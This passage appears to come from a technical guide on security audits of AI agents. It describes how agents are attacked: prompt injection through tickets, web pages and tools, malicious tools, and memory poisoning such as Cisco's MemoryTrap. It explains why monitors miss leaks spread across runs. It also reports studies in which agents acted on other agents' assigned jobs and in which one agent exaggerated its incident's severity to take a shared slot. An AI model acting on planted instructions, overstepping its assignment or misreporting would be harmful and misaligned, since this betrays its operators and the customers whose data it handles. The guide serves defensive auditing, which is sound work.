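The agencies' joint guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May, is the closest thing to an official checklist for companies that run agents. The agencies come from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Besides the registry, they ask operators to:

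- restrict agents to approved tools and approved versions of them
- give agents the fewest privileges their tasks need, and check authorisation on each request
- let designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval
- start with little access and autonomy, and expand them in stages
- keep logs that the agent can't alter
- arrange regular penetration tests and red-team exercises aimed at agents, and outside reviews of systems with high privileges

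An auditor can check most of these recommendations directly, but others, such as building "AI literacy", are too vague to test. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The support agent reads customer records on a server that holds a payment key, so the company has arguably departed from this advice. That belongs in the audit report as a departure from guidance, separate from any vulnerability. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested live monitoring and a way to halt an agent, which a tester can try.

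NIST's work concentrates on identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), published in October, sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they require each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't meet every tenet, so an auditor should check that a remedy exists before criticising a company for lacking it. Least privilege is difficult to set for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict, and NIST asks how to do it in a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026).

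NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens in September. It has also been adapting its catalogue of federal security controls to AI. In *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, Waters (2025) reported that autonomous agents were one of the reasons for this plan. In early 2026, NIST was still collecting comments on an outline for predictive AI.

All of this guidance is voluntary, although a contract or regulator may make parts of it binding on a particular company.

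### Full access or testing from outside

With full access, the auditor reads the code, configuration, standing instructions, permission rules and logs. This would quickly reveal the bug in the support agent's `run_report`. To find the same bug, a tester outside the company would have to guess the path of an existing file.

Even an auditor with full access can't see everything. The running system may differ from the code the auditor received, and the company often can't show what its suppliers run. The auditor also can't establish what the model will do by reading code.

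Testing from outside exercises the real deployment, including settings that nobody documented. But the tester can't see effects inside the system, such as a note saved to memory. A failed attack is also hard to interpret. If the agent ignores a planted instruction, a guardrail may have blocked the call, or the model may not have proposed the call that time, in which case the next attempt could succeed.

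*Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the policy think tank IAPS, recommends giving outside auditors enough access, independence, expertise and resources to do the job. It mainly addresses powerful general models, but the case for access is probably stronger for agents because their security depends heavily on configuration. Where possible, the auditor should have full access but still run the tests from each attacker's starting position. If the company allows only outside testing, the report should list the parts of the inventory that nobody examined.

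### Building a test copy

Testing on the live system could send real customer data to strangers. The usual answer is a copy with the real guardrails but fake data and credentials:

1. **Copy the software and its rules.** Use the same model version, harness, standing instructions, filters, sandbox and approval prompts. Testers often want to switch approvals off to save time, but then they are testing a different system.
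2. **Replace the data.** Invent customers and files with the same structure as the real ones, and put a canary in each protected item. Records named "Test User 1" are a poor choice, because the six agencies warn that agents may behave differently when an evaluation is under way.
3. **Issue new credentials.** They should have the same scopes as the real ones but work only inside the test copy. Narrower scopes would hide real chains, and wider ones would create false ones.
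4. **Capture everything that leaves.** Send email to a server that stores it without delivering it, and payments to a dummy service. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guidance also recommends a strict list of permitted network addresses and a monitored gateway for any access the agent needs.
5. **Test the isolation.** Before starting the agent, try to reach an outside address and a production system from the copy. Both attempts should fail. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the agents got out through shared infrastructure.
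6. **Reset after each run.** Otherwise a note that `remember` saved in one test could change the result of the next. To test delayed attacks, keep the memory on purpose and record which runs share it.

The auditor should then give the copy some ordinary tickets and compare its tool calls with those in the live logs. The audit scope should list the differences that remain. The auditor will need read-only access to the production system to check a few facts, such as the scopes of the live credentials.

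### A scope for the support agent

Suppose an outside company provides the mail service behind `send_email`, and the inventory finds no second agent. The core of the scope could look like this.

| Attacker and starting access | Protected asset | What counts as a violation | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can open a ticket | Payment key and other files outside the reports folder | A canary from one of these files leaves the test copy by any route | Captured email and gateway log |
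| Customer who asks for someone else's details | Other customers' records | An email contains a canary from a record that doesn't belong to its recipient | Captured email |
| Mail supplier that controls the tool's results | Customer records | A customer's canary reaches the supplier in anything except a reply to that customer | Log of requests to the mail service |
| Second agent | None at present | The company must add a condition before connecting one | Inventory |
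| No attacker, ordinary tickets only | Customer records | An email contains a canary from a record that doesn't belong to its recipient | Captured email |

The scope excludes administrators of the server, because they could read the key without using the agent. The auditor has full access to the code, configuration and logs, but may attack only the test copy. Because `remember` can carry a stolen value into a later run, the auditor has to search for canaries in everything the test copy sends throughout the test period, including replies to unrelated tickets.

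## Reviewing permissions, delegation and combinations of tools

Before running any test, an auditor can work out on paper whether the agent has the power to cause each of the violations listed in the scope. This review takes little effort compared with live testing, and its results don't depend on how the model responds in a particular run.

### Working out what the agent can do

A tool list tends to understate an agent's power because it describes what each developer meant the tool to do. The support agent's list describes `run_report` as opening saved reports, but the path-traversal bug lets the tool open any file its account can read.

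A tool can perform an operation only if its code, its credential's scopes and the account behind the credential all allow it. Writing ∩ for the overlap between sets:

**tool's authority = what the code will do ∩ what the scopes cover ∩ what the account may do**

The agent's effective authority is everything its tools can do between them, plus everything other agents will do at its request. An auditor can build the list in this order:

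1. For each tool, write down every operation its code will perform for some input the model could supply.
2. Cross out the operations that the credential's scopes don't cover.
3. Cross out the operations that the account can't perform. Take the account's rights from the system that enforces them, such as the database's own list of grants, because documentation goes out of date.
4. Mark the operations that go ahead without a person's approval.
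5. Repeat these steps for each agent that this one can call, and add the results.
6. For each credential the agent can read, add whatever that credential allows.

The last step is easy to forget. The support agent has no payment tool, but `run_report` can read the payment key and `send_email` can pass it on. Anyone who can steer the agent can therefore do whatever the key permits.

Standing approvals can be hard to find. Some exist because a user once clicked "always allow", and others because an update changed a default. The developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans of its coding agent, Claude Code. The auditor should therefore read the approval settings from the running installation. An instruction in the agent's prompt such as "always ask before deleting" doesn't count as an approval rule because, as Muruaga points out,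 the model can ignore it. A note in the agent's memory claiming that someone has already approved refunds doesn't count either.

The auditor then compares the rights the company has granted with the rights the agent has used and the rights its job needs. For the support agent, ninety days of logs might produce this:

| Tool | Granted | Used | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Every ticket ever opened | Current tickets | The current ticket and the same customer's earlier ones |
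| `search_customers` | Every field of every record | Names, plans and recent orders | The same fields, for this customer only |
| `run_report` | Any file the account can read | Two export reports | Those two reports |
| `fetch_url` | Any web address | The company's help pages | The company's help pages |
| `send_email` | Any recipient | Ticket authors | The author of the current ticket |
| `remember` | Any text, loaded into every later run | Notes on known faults | Notes that an employee has checked |

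Comparing the rights the agent was granted with those it has used quickly gives the company a first list of rights to remove. It shouldn't remove them all automatically, since a right that nobody used in ninety days may be essential at the end of the tax year. Rights the agent used but didn't need are more worrying, because either the agent does things its job doesn't require or someone has already been steering it. Logs don't show which rights the agent needs, so the auditor has to ask whoever is responsible for the support desk.

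Even an accurate table doesn't show who the agent is acting for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify that too.

### Permission to act and work assigned

Excess rights would matter less if agents kept to their assigned work, and Kanchi (2026) tested whether they do in *Permitted but Unauthorized*. In the main experiment, two copies of a model each prepared a software release on a shared platform. Each agent had a written record of which jobs were its own, but its account could also cancel the other agent's jobs. Nobody attacked the system or asked either agent to interfere. A program used the logs to count a crossing whenever an agent changed something assigned to the other.

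Kanchi kept the permissions and the task the same and varied the reward, the menu of suggested actions and the instructions. The reward was either independent or competitive, where an agent gained when the other did badly. The menu either included or omitted actions on the other agent's jobs, and the instructions either stated or omitted what such an action would achieve. The agents had the tools for interfering in every condition. Each of three models ran 52 episodes per condition, and the table gives the number of episodes with a crossing.

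| Reward | Actions on the other agent's jobs | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, with the effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed, with the effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

With the same permissions, Sonnet 4.5 went from no crossings to a crossing in every episode. An auditor should therefore record the menu of actions the harness shows the model as well as the permissions behind it. Leaving an action off the menu is a weak control, though, because the tool still works and a planted instruction could name it. The study excluded prompt injection, so it didn't test this.

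Kanchi designed the experiment, a simulation, so that interference was advantageous. The agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of 1,247 episodes, so the only evidence that it could succeed legitimately is a calculation of optimal play. The interference rates are therefore a poor guide to how often agents interfere in ordinary offices.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't cross in any of 100 episodes. This slightly overstates their restraint, because 20 of the episodes didn't list the tempting actions, and hardly any model crossed in that condition. In a more direct comparison using a queue of security incidents, neither crossed in ten episodes, while Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in nine out of ten. The newer models mostly explained that interfering would be harmful or unfair, and much less often that they had no right to touch the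 other agent's incident, so they might cross if doing so looked helpful.

Kanchi also tested two ways of enforcing the assignments in a version of the incident queue where both agents had time to finish. One was a fixed rule that refused any action on an incident assigned to someone else, and the other was a smaller model that approved or refused each call. Without a defence, Sonnet 4.5 acted on incidents assigned to the other agent in 27 of 40 episodes, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. With DeepSeek, the figures were 24 and 14. Each defence cut these actions to zero, which the fixed rule does by definition, and missed deadlines to at most one.

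The remaining missed deadline occurred because an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident to take a shared slot. Neither defence could block the call, because both checked only whose incident it named. Even when every action stays within an agent's assignment, an auditor still has to check how those actions affect others.

### What happens when one agent calls another

Suppose the company later connects a refund agent and lets the support agent send it requests. If the support agent passes on its own login, the refund agent can read customer records that refunds don't require, and an attacker who compromises either agent gets everything the login allows. If the refund agent uses its own login instead, it receives the request from an agent it trusts and may have no record that the request began with a stranger's ticket. The support agent can then trigger refunds that neither it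 nor the stranger was authorized to make.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose a demanding standard for such systems. They assume that an attacker fully controls what the model outputs, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority delegated to it. Their eight requirements work well as questions for an audit:

| Requirement | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
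| Traceable origin | Can the company trace a refund back to the person who granted the authority for it? |
| Narrowing | Does the receiving agent get only the rights its part of the task needs? |
| Bound credentials | Does a copied token fail when someone uses it from another machine? |
| Short life | Does the token expire soon after the task? |
| Rotation | Does the system replace its keys automatically? |
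| Revocation | If an administrator withdraws the first agent's authority, does the second agent lose it too? |
| Tamper-evident audit | Does the log link each action to the whole chain of delegation? |
| Enforcement outside the model | Would a forbidden call fail even if the model insisted on it? |

They first built a basic system in which every agent shares one broad token and the model decides what it may do. This system failed against all four of their attacks: misuse of an agent's legitimate authority, a stolen token, an agent acquiring extra rights and a compromised sub-agent. They then examined the defaults of four products by running a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and reading MCP's authorisation specification. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements by default, though none is presented as an authorisation system. MCP did better,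 with short-lived tokens that work only on the server they were issued for, but it doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another.

These ratings depend partly on judgement. The paper rates MCP twice, once as a product and once as a standard, and the two ratings differ on rotation, revocation and audit. An auditor should check the version and settings of the system they are auditing.

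Dantuluri and Sundi's remedy is a broker, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. It issues a new, narrower token at each handover and checks it on every call. Their version rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in their test and added about 2.6 microseconds per decision. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent holding a broad token could perform all 8,100 actions in a simulated environment, compared with an average of 1.5 when the broker was used.

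The difference between 8,100 and 1.5 follows largely from the set-up. The broad token covered everything by design, and 1.5 was the average size of the task the broker allowed. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and put more weight on the second number not growing with the environment. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they tested the broker without a live model. The broker also can't stop misuse within the delegated task. If the support agent's task includes emailing ticket authors, a hijacked agent can still email them.

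### Making authority shrink at each step

Muruaga defines precisely what narrowing should mean. An agent's scope has four parts: the resources R it may touch, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X it must never make. When one agent delegates to another, software outside the model combines the first agent's scope with the one set for the second agent's role:

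**(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)**

The second agent keeps only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, while the prohibitions from both apply. Spending limits and similar budgets cannot increase. An agent further down the chain can therefore never reach more than the one before it. Muruaga tested the implementation on 99 scripted chains of two to eight handovers, and all gave the expected result.

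In the refund example, the support agent isn't permitted to make refunds, so "refund" isn't in the overlap. The refund agent can't make a refund at the support agent's request, even though its own role allows refunds. This is the right outcome for a stranger's ticket, but the rule can be inconvenient because a coordinating agent's scope has to include every right its sub-agents will need, even rights it has no tool to use. An auditor should therefore look hardest at the first agent in the chain. The rule prevents authority from growing after that point, but it doesn't limit how much the company grants at the start.

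### Checking tools in combination

Each right in the agent's table may be reasonable on its own, but two or three of them together may not be. The simplest way to find such combinations is to label the tools. Most people now use the labels from Willison (2025), *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can leak the private data. Willison warned that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, so a user can give an agent all three without noticing.

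A single tool may have several labels. Willison gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which could read public bug reports, read private code and publish proposed changes. Exits are also easy to overlook, because loading an image or offering the user a link to click can carry data out just as `fetch_url` can.

The support agent's tools have these labels:

| Tool | Reads untrusted content | Reaches private data | Sends data out |
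|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Yes | | |
| `fetch_url` | Yes | | Yes |
| `search_customers` | | Yes | |
| `run_report` | | Yes | |
| `send_email` | | | Yes |
| `remember` | | | |

Two ways in, two ways to reach private data and two ways out give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidate chains. Removing `fetch_url` eliminates one way in and one way out, leaving 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 chains. The table compares this fix with the popular alternative of letting the agent email only the ticket's author.

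| Candidate chain | After removing `fetch_url` | If email can go only to the ticket's author |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` → `search_customers` → `send_email` | Open | Open |
| `read_ticket` → `run_report` → `send_email` | Open | Open |
| `read_ticket` → `search_customers` → `fetch_url` | Closed | Open |
| `read_ticket` → `run_report` → `fetch_url` | Closed | Open |
| `fetch_url` → `search_customers` → `send_email` | Closed | Closed unless the attacker opened the ticket |
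| `fetch_url` → `run_report` → `send_email` | Closed | Closed unless the attacker opened the ticket |
| `fetch_url` → `search_customers` → `fetch_url` | Closed | Open |
| `fetch_url` → `run_report` → `fetch_url` | Closed | Open |

The email rule helps only against attackers who haven't opened a ticket, such as the owner of a web page the agent visits, and they can get around it by opening one.

A better fix is to stop the model from choosing which customer to look up. The harness could pass `search_customers` the identity of the person who opened the ticket, so that the agent can look up only that person's record. The company would then have to accept tickets only from logged-in customers, because anyone can type someone else's address into a web form. Together, these changes block the `search_customers` chain. Restricting `run_report` to the two export reports blocks the other chain, provided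 those reports contain nothing private.

The number of chains depends on the labels, which are easy to get wrong. If customers can edit their own names and notes, their records contain text that an outsider wrote, and `search_customers` is a third way in. The agent then has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 candidate chains, or four without `fetch_url`. These are still only candidates, because the labels don't show whether the model would follow the planted text or whether a guardrail would stop the call.

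### The Rule of Two and its critics

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the same idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The support agent has all three, so under this rule the company should supervise or redesign it.

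Willison welcomed Meta's rule. In *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025), he wrote that his trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's "change state" also covers other harm, such as deleting files. He later added that Meta's diagram was wrong to mark the combination of A (untrusted input) and C (changing state) as safe, because an agent with both can do harm without access to private data. For example, a support agent with no access to customer records could still send abusive emails from the company's address. Meta has since changed the diagram, and its post describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege that doesn't cover every risk.

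Meta also suggests that an agent with A and B could send email only to "trusted recipients". That is sound if the company chose the recipients, but not if anyone can become a trusted recipient by opening a ticket.

The rule applies to one session, and Meta counts a fresh context window as a new session. The support agent's `remember` tool can carry a stolen value or a planted instruction from one session into another, so two runs that each satisfy the rule may break it together. Meta doesn't say whether writing to the agent's own memory counts as changing state. It's safer for an auditor to assume it does, and to label all runs that share a memory as one session.

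Supervision has its own weakness, which Meta acknowledges. A user may approve a warning without reading it.

### Blocking combinations automatically

Software can also enforce the combination check while the agent runs. With Muruaga's list X, the software records which types of action the agent has already taken and blocks any action that would complete a banned combination. To write the list, a company sorts its tools into action types, names the outcomes it wants to prevent, works out the shortest sequence of actions that would produce each one, and checks that the list covers them all. In four simulated workplaces, each workplace's list needed three to seven banned pairs and two to eight longer sequences.

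Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the attack didn't depend on tricking the model. Across the benchmark's four workplaces, the system cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero. The rate for destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and for unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. In a separate run with a different model, the system also lowered the agent's task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the researcher simulated a person approving some blocked actions.

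The protection depends heavily on the list of banned pairs. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when one banned pair was missing. In a third benchmark, two kinds of data-export tool got past the check because the classifier had labelled them as "write" tools. Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks, so an outside team might find more gaps. An attack also succeeds if it reads the data in one session and sends it in another, because the record of past actions restarts with each session.

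Banning "read a customer record, then send an email" would stop the support agent from doing its job. Muruaga's system lets the declared task override a banned pair of actions, but the support desk's task includes both actions, so the override would allow the attack chain again. The company needs finer action types that separate "read this customer's record" from "read another customer's record". Someone has to write code to tell them apart, which is much the same work as fixing `search_customers`.

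### How common risky combinations are

There is good evidence that people can exploit combinations of tools, but much less on how many deployed agents have a dangerous combination. Willison's 2025 post lists well over a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed most of these flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. The list contains only successful attacks, so it can't be used to estimate how common dangerous combinations are.

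*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a developer has already installed one malicious tool and examines whether it can interfere with the legitimate tools beside it. The malicious tool is described as helping another tool, for example by preparing its input. The model then calls it just before or after that tool, and it can collect the data or alter the results.

Their scanner, Chord, generated such tools automatically and ran test agents against 66 real tools from two popular frameworks, LangChain and Llama-Index. It inserted a malicious tool into the work of at least 75% of them. Among those, it collected data in 72% and altered results in 68%, so each attack worked on about half of all 66 tools.

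The 75% is a share of tools, and it applies only when a hostile tool is present alongside them. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of agents are open to attack, or that they combine untrusted content, private data and an exit. The study is still useful for labelling tools. Any tool from a supplier the company doesn't trust counts as a source of untrusted content, because its description and results enter the context, and as an exit, because the supplier receives whatever the model passes to it.

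In a newer survey cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 MCP servers on the internet. More than 40% offered tools without authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers they tested had at least one flaw in how they handled logins. These findings are a good reason to check the authentication of every server in the inventory, but they don't show which tools share an agent. With no reliable base rate to quote, an auditor has to count the tool combinations in the system being audited.

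### Violations that no single run reveals

The checks so far cover one agent doing one task. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that monitoring a single run, however closely, cannot detect some violations.

Their example is a scheduling assistant. It may tell outsiders when its user is free, but the reasons she is busy must not affect what it tells them. Consider two runs:

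| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for a team meeting | Find a time for a team meeting |
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Why another slot is busy | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Each offer is fine on its own, since both slots are free. But the runs differ only in the confidential reason, so unless the assistant chooses randomly, that reason must have affected the offer. Someone who knows the pattern could learn about the interview from the slot offered.

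The paper states the rule for a set of runs. For any two runs *t* and *t′* in the set:

**if low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and D(hi(*t*)) = D(hi(*t′*)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*))**

Here low is the request and its declared purpose, and hi is the sensitive information the agent can read. D keeps only the part of hi that the agent may use for that purpose, in this case which slots are free. The agent discloses obs, and α keeps the parts of obs that are relevant to the policy, such as the slot offered.

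If the set contains only one run, *t* and *t′* are the same run and agree on everything, so no single run can break the rule. A monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every run, so it never detects this kind of violation. A better model or more detailed logs of the run being judged would make no difference.

The condition about false alarms matters because a monitor could prevent the leak by blocking every offer once the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar, but it would also block harmless offers. The other ways to detect the leak involve comparing runs, either live or in an audit. A designer can also prevent the leak by showing only the free slots to the part of the system that writes the offer.

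Pandey and colleagues tested the idea on nine language models acting as judges, using ten versions of the scheduling example three times each. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in the 30 trials, and the ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three. It also blocked one of the 30 harmless controls, so it probably hadn't recognised the leak. All nine blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider every time, so they weren't simply lenient. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. The paper reports no comparable figure for harmless pairs, so it's unclear how many false alarms this method would raise.

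They also looked for the leak in a real agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 80 episodes that varied only the hidden reason, they found none, which puts the true rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had indicated a leak, but when they read the replies, they saw that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their software had counted a difference in wording as a leak. An auditor who compares runs should read the raw output before reporting a finding.

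The same method would work for a rule such as "a customer's past complaints must not affect how quickly we offer a refund". The auditor could write pairs of identical tickets from customers who differ only in their past complaints, and send each pair to the test copy several times because a model's replies vary by chance.

The theorem doesn't apply to the support agent's data leaks. When the agent looks up customer B and emails the record to customer A, the history of that one run contains the lookup, the record and the recipient. A check limited to the `send_email` call may miss the leak, but a check that also covers the earlier steps can catch it without comparing runs.

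Pandey and colleagues also tested such a case, in which an agent using the model Qwen3-30B shared calendar details in steps that were each acceptable but together exceeded what the user had agreed to. This happened in 22 of 60 runs with no guard, and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task. A guard that tracked everything the agent had disclosed so far prevented this in every run and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An equivalent guard for the support agent would record whose data has entered the context and check it against the recipient before `send_email` runs.

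## Tracing what enters the agent's context and memory

The permission review shows what the agent could do if someone steered it. To find out who can steer it and how long their influence lasts, the auditor draws up a context map, which traces every item the model reads back to the people who can write it.

### Building a context map

The auditor can build the map in the test copy:

1. Record the complete input to the model at several steps of ordinary runs. Documentation often leaves out saved notes and automatic summaries.
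2. Divide the input into items and find out which part of the system supplied each one.
3. For each item, write down who can change it, including anyone who can change the material it was made from.
4. Find out how long the item lasts and what deletes it.
5. List the later tasks, users and agents that will receive it.
6. Check whether a later reader could still tell who wrote it.

For the support agent, the result might look like this:

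| Item | Who can write it | How long it lasts | Who sees it later | Does its origin survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Anyone who can fill in the web form | Until staff delete it | Any run that opens it | Yes, until the model restates it |
| Web page | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there | One run, unless the agent saves part of it | Later steps of that run | The address is in the tool call, but rarely in a summary |
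| Tool description | The tool's developer or the MCP server's operator | Until one of them changes it | Every run | Usually, through the tool's name |
| Tool result | Whoever wrote the underlying data, such as a customer who edits their own record | One run | Later steps of that run | The tool's name does, the author's often doesn't |
| Skill or project instruction file | Staff, and the authors of any add-on or repository they install | Until someone edits it | Every run that loads it | The file's name does, the author of each line doesn't |
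| Conversation history | The customer, the agent and all the sources above | Until the conversation ends, partly as a summary | Later steps of the conversation | Often lost in the summary |
| Shared workspace, if the company adds a refund agent | Every agent with write access | Until someone clears it | Every agent with read access | Only if the software records the writer |
| Note saved with `remember` | The agent, and so anyone whose text it reads | Indefinitely | Every later run, for every customer | No |

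The last row is the most worrying, because a stranger's text can reach every customer's session with nothing to show where it came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record evidence, recommends that each saved memory carry its source, time, author, supporting evidence and history of changes. Each memory should also show whether the agent observed or inferred its content. Without these records, a later check can examine only the memory's wording.

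Instruction and configuration files are easy to overlook because they seem to be part of the company's own software. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes flaws in Claude Code that let the settings in a stranger's repository run commands and steal API keys when a user cloned and opened it. Some of these settings act on the harness directly, so the auditor should map them even if the model never reads them.

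### How a claim gains authority

Suppose a ticket contains a false statement that a supervisor has approved refunds for everyone affected by last week's fault. The support agent saves a note about the fault that includes the approval. A week later, it reads the note while helping another customer and tells the company's new refund agent that the refund is approved. The refund agent trusts the support agent and pays the refund.

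The stranger's claim moved from the ticket into memory, where nothing marked it as unverified. It then passed from one customer's session into another's, without any check that the second session should receive it. Finally it reached the refund agent, which didn't look for a real approval, meaning a decision by an authorised person that the software can look up. Text in the context can't substitute for one.

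This can happen without an attacker. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, had models shorten notes saying that an action was authorised but that nobody had verified the authorisation. Ordinary summaries lost the "unverified" status in 10–13% of cases. Notes compressed for memory lost it in 36–90%, depending on which of five models wrote them. Those five were fairly small open-weight models, so stronger ones may do better. Other models, acting as safety monitors, approved risky actions more often after this kind of shortening, even when the caveat survived elsewhere in the note.

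Agents without a memory feature have the same problem in long conversations. When a conversation gets too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary (compaction). *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that a memory feature can leave out a suspicious item, whereas a compaction summary has to cover everything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes how summaries also merge many sourced episodes into one unsourced account. A later reader can't tell whether five customers reported a fault or one person reported it five times.

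### Following a harmless marker

The auditor can test whether text travels along the routes on the map by planting a marker, a unique and harmless piece of text, in an untrusted source and searching for it later. Markers show what gets into the system and how far it goes, whereas canaries in protected data show what gets out.

An invented fact, such as a fault in a printer model that doesn't exist, is enough to show where text travels. A harmless request, such as asking the agent to end its replies with a particular word, also shows whether the text changes the agent's behaviour. For the support agent, the test could run as follows:

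1. Run a set of ordinary tasks without the marker, for comparison.
2. Open a ticket that contains the marker and let the agent finish its reply.
3. Search the memory store, shared files and saved summaries for the marker.
4. Start a new session for the same customer on a related subject, and search the recorded input to the model.
5. Repeat this for a different customer, and for any other agent that shares the store.
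6. Compare the replies and tool calls with those from the first step.
7. Delete the original note and repeat the later sessions, in case the agent has made copies.

The auditor should record separately whether the agent stored the marker, retrieved it and acted on it. If the marker turns up in another customer's session, the separation between customers has failed, even if the agent ignored the marker. An exact text search will miss some copies because memory software rewrites what it saves. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, used a model to look for reworded and partial copies as well as exact ones. An auditor who does the same should read a sample of the model's judgements.

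Cisco used a marker of this kind to demonstrate MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code. A user asks the agent to set up a repository and approves installing its software packages. A script in one of the packages then rewrites the agent's memory files for every project and changes a setting so that extra text enters the context before each prompt. As a harmless proof, the researchers planted an instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and the agent obeyed on every prompt. The change persisted across projects, sessions and reboots. The researchers then planted false coding rules, and the agent advised storing a secret API key directly in the project's source code, with no warning.

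The version Cisco tested loaded the start of each memory file into the system prompt, where the operator's instructions go. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem, because memory files no longer have the same authority over the model's core instructions. Poisoned memories that enter the context by another route could still influence the model. Cisco's post doesn't mention a change to the setting that adds text before each prompt, so an auditor should test that setting separately.

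Anthropic holds that a script running as the user may change the user's settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. Such a script could already do anything the user could, so it's hard to call the memory change a new breach. But the poisoned memory can keep leading the agent to give bad advice after the user has removed the package. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, one of Cisco's researchers calls the update the right fix for the attack path they found, but asks how many other tools trust stored context the same way.

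In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco warns that a poisoned memory may also reach other users and subagents. Cisco's post demonstrates the attack only on one user's machine, so auditors need a separate marker test to check whether it spreads between users.

### How often planted memories take effect

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent misleading emails and calendar invites to simulated office assistants. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail there. The researchers tested 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four models. The agents stored about 98% of the planted items, which later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time on average. The researchers chose each later request to match the planted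 item, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often such items would affect ordinary work.

Yang and colleagues come closer to that. They added one poisoned tool result to an agent's first task, then let it continue with other tasks in the same field, such as banking or travel. The table gives their results for GPT-5.6 Luna with an ordinary planted instruction and with one that another model refined for each memory system.

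| Memory system | Runs that stored it | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that acted on it | Runs with at least one such task | Same, with refined wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

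Graphiti stored the poison almost as often as A-MEM but retrieved it much less often, a difference that an auditor who looked only at the store would miss. Deleting the first bad entry may not be enough, because in A-MEM about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved ordinary poison found it in entries that the system had written or rewritten since the attack.

The amount of other material in memory also affects the results. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before a mixed series of tasks, the share of later tasks affected fell to between 0% and 5.3%. Letta, which had been among the most vulnerable systems, was unaffected. But with Memora, at least one later task still went wrong in 45.2% of runs. A marker test on an empty memory could therefore be badly misleading, so the test copy should hold about as many notes as the live system.

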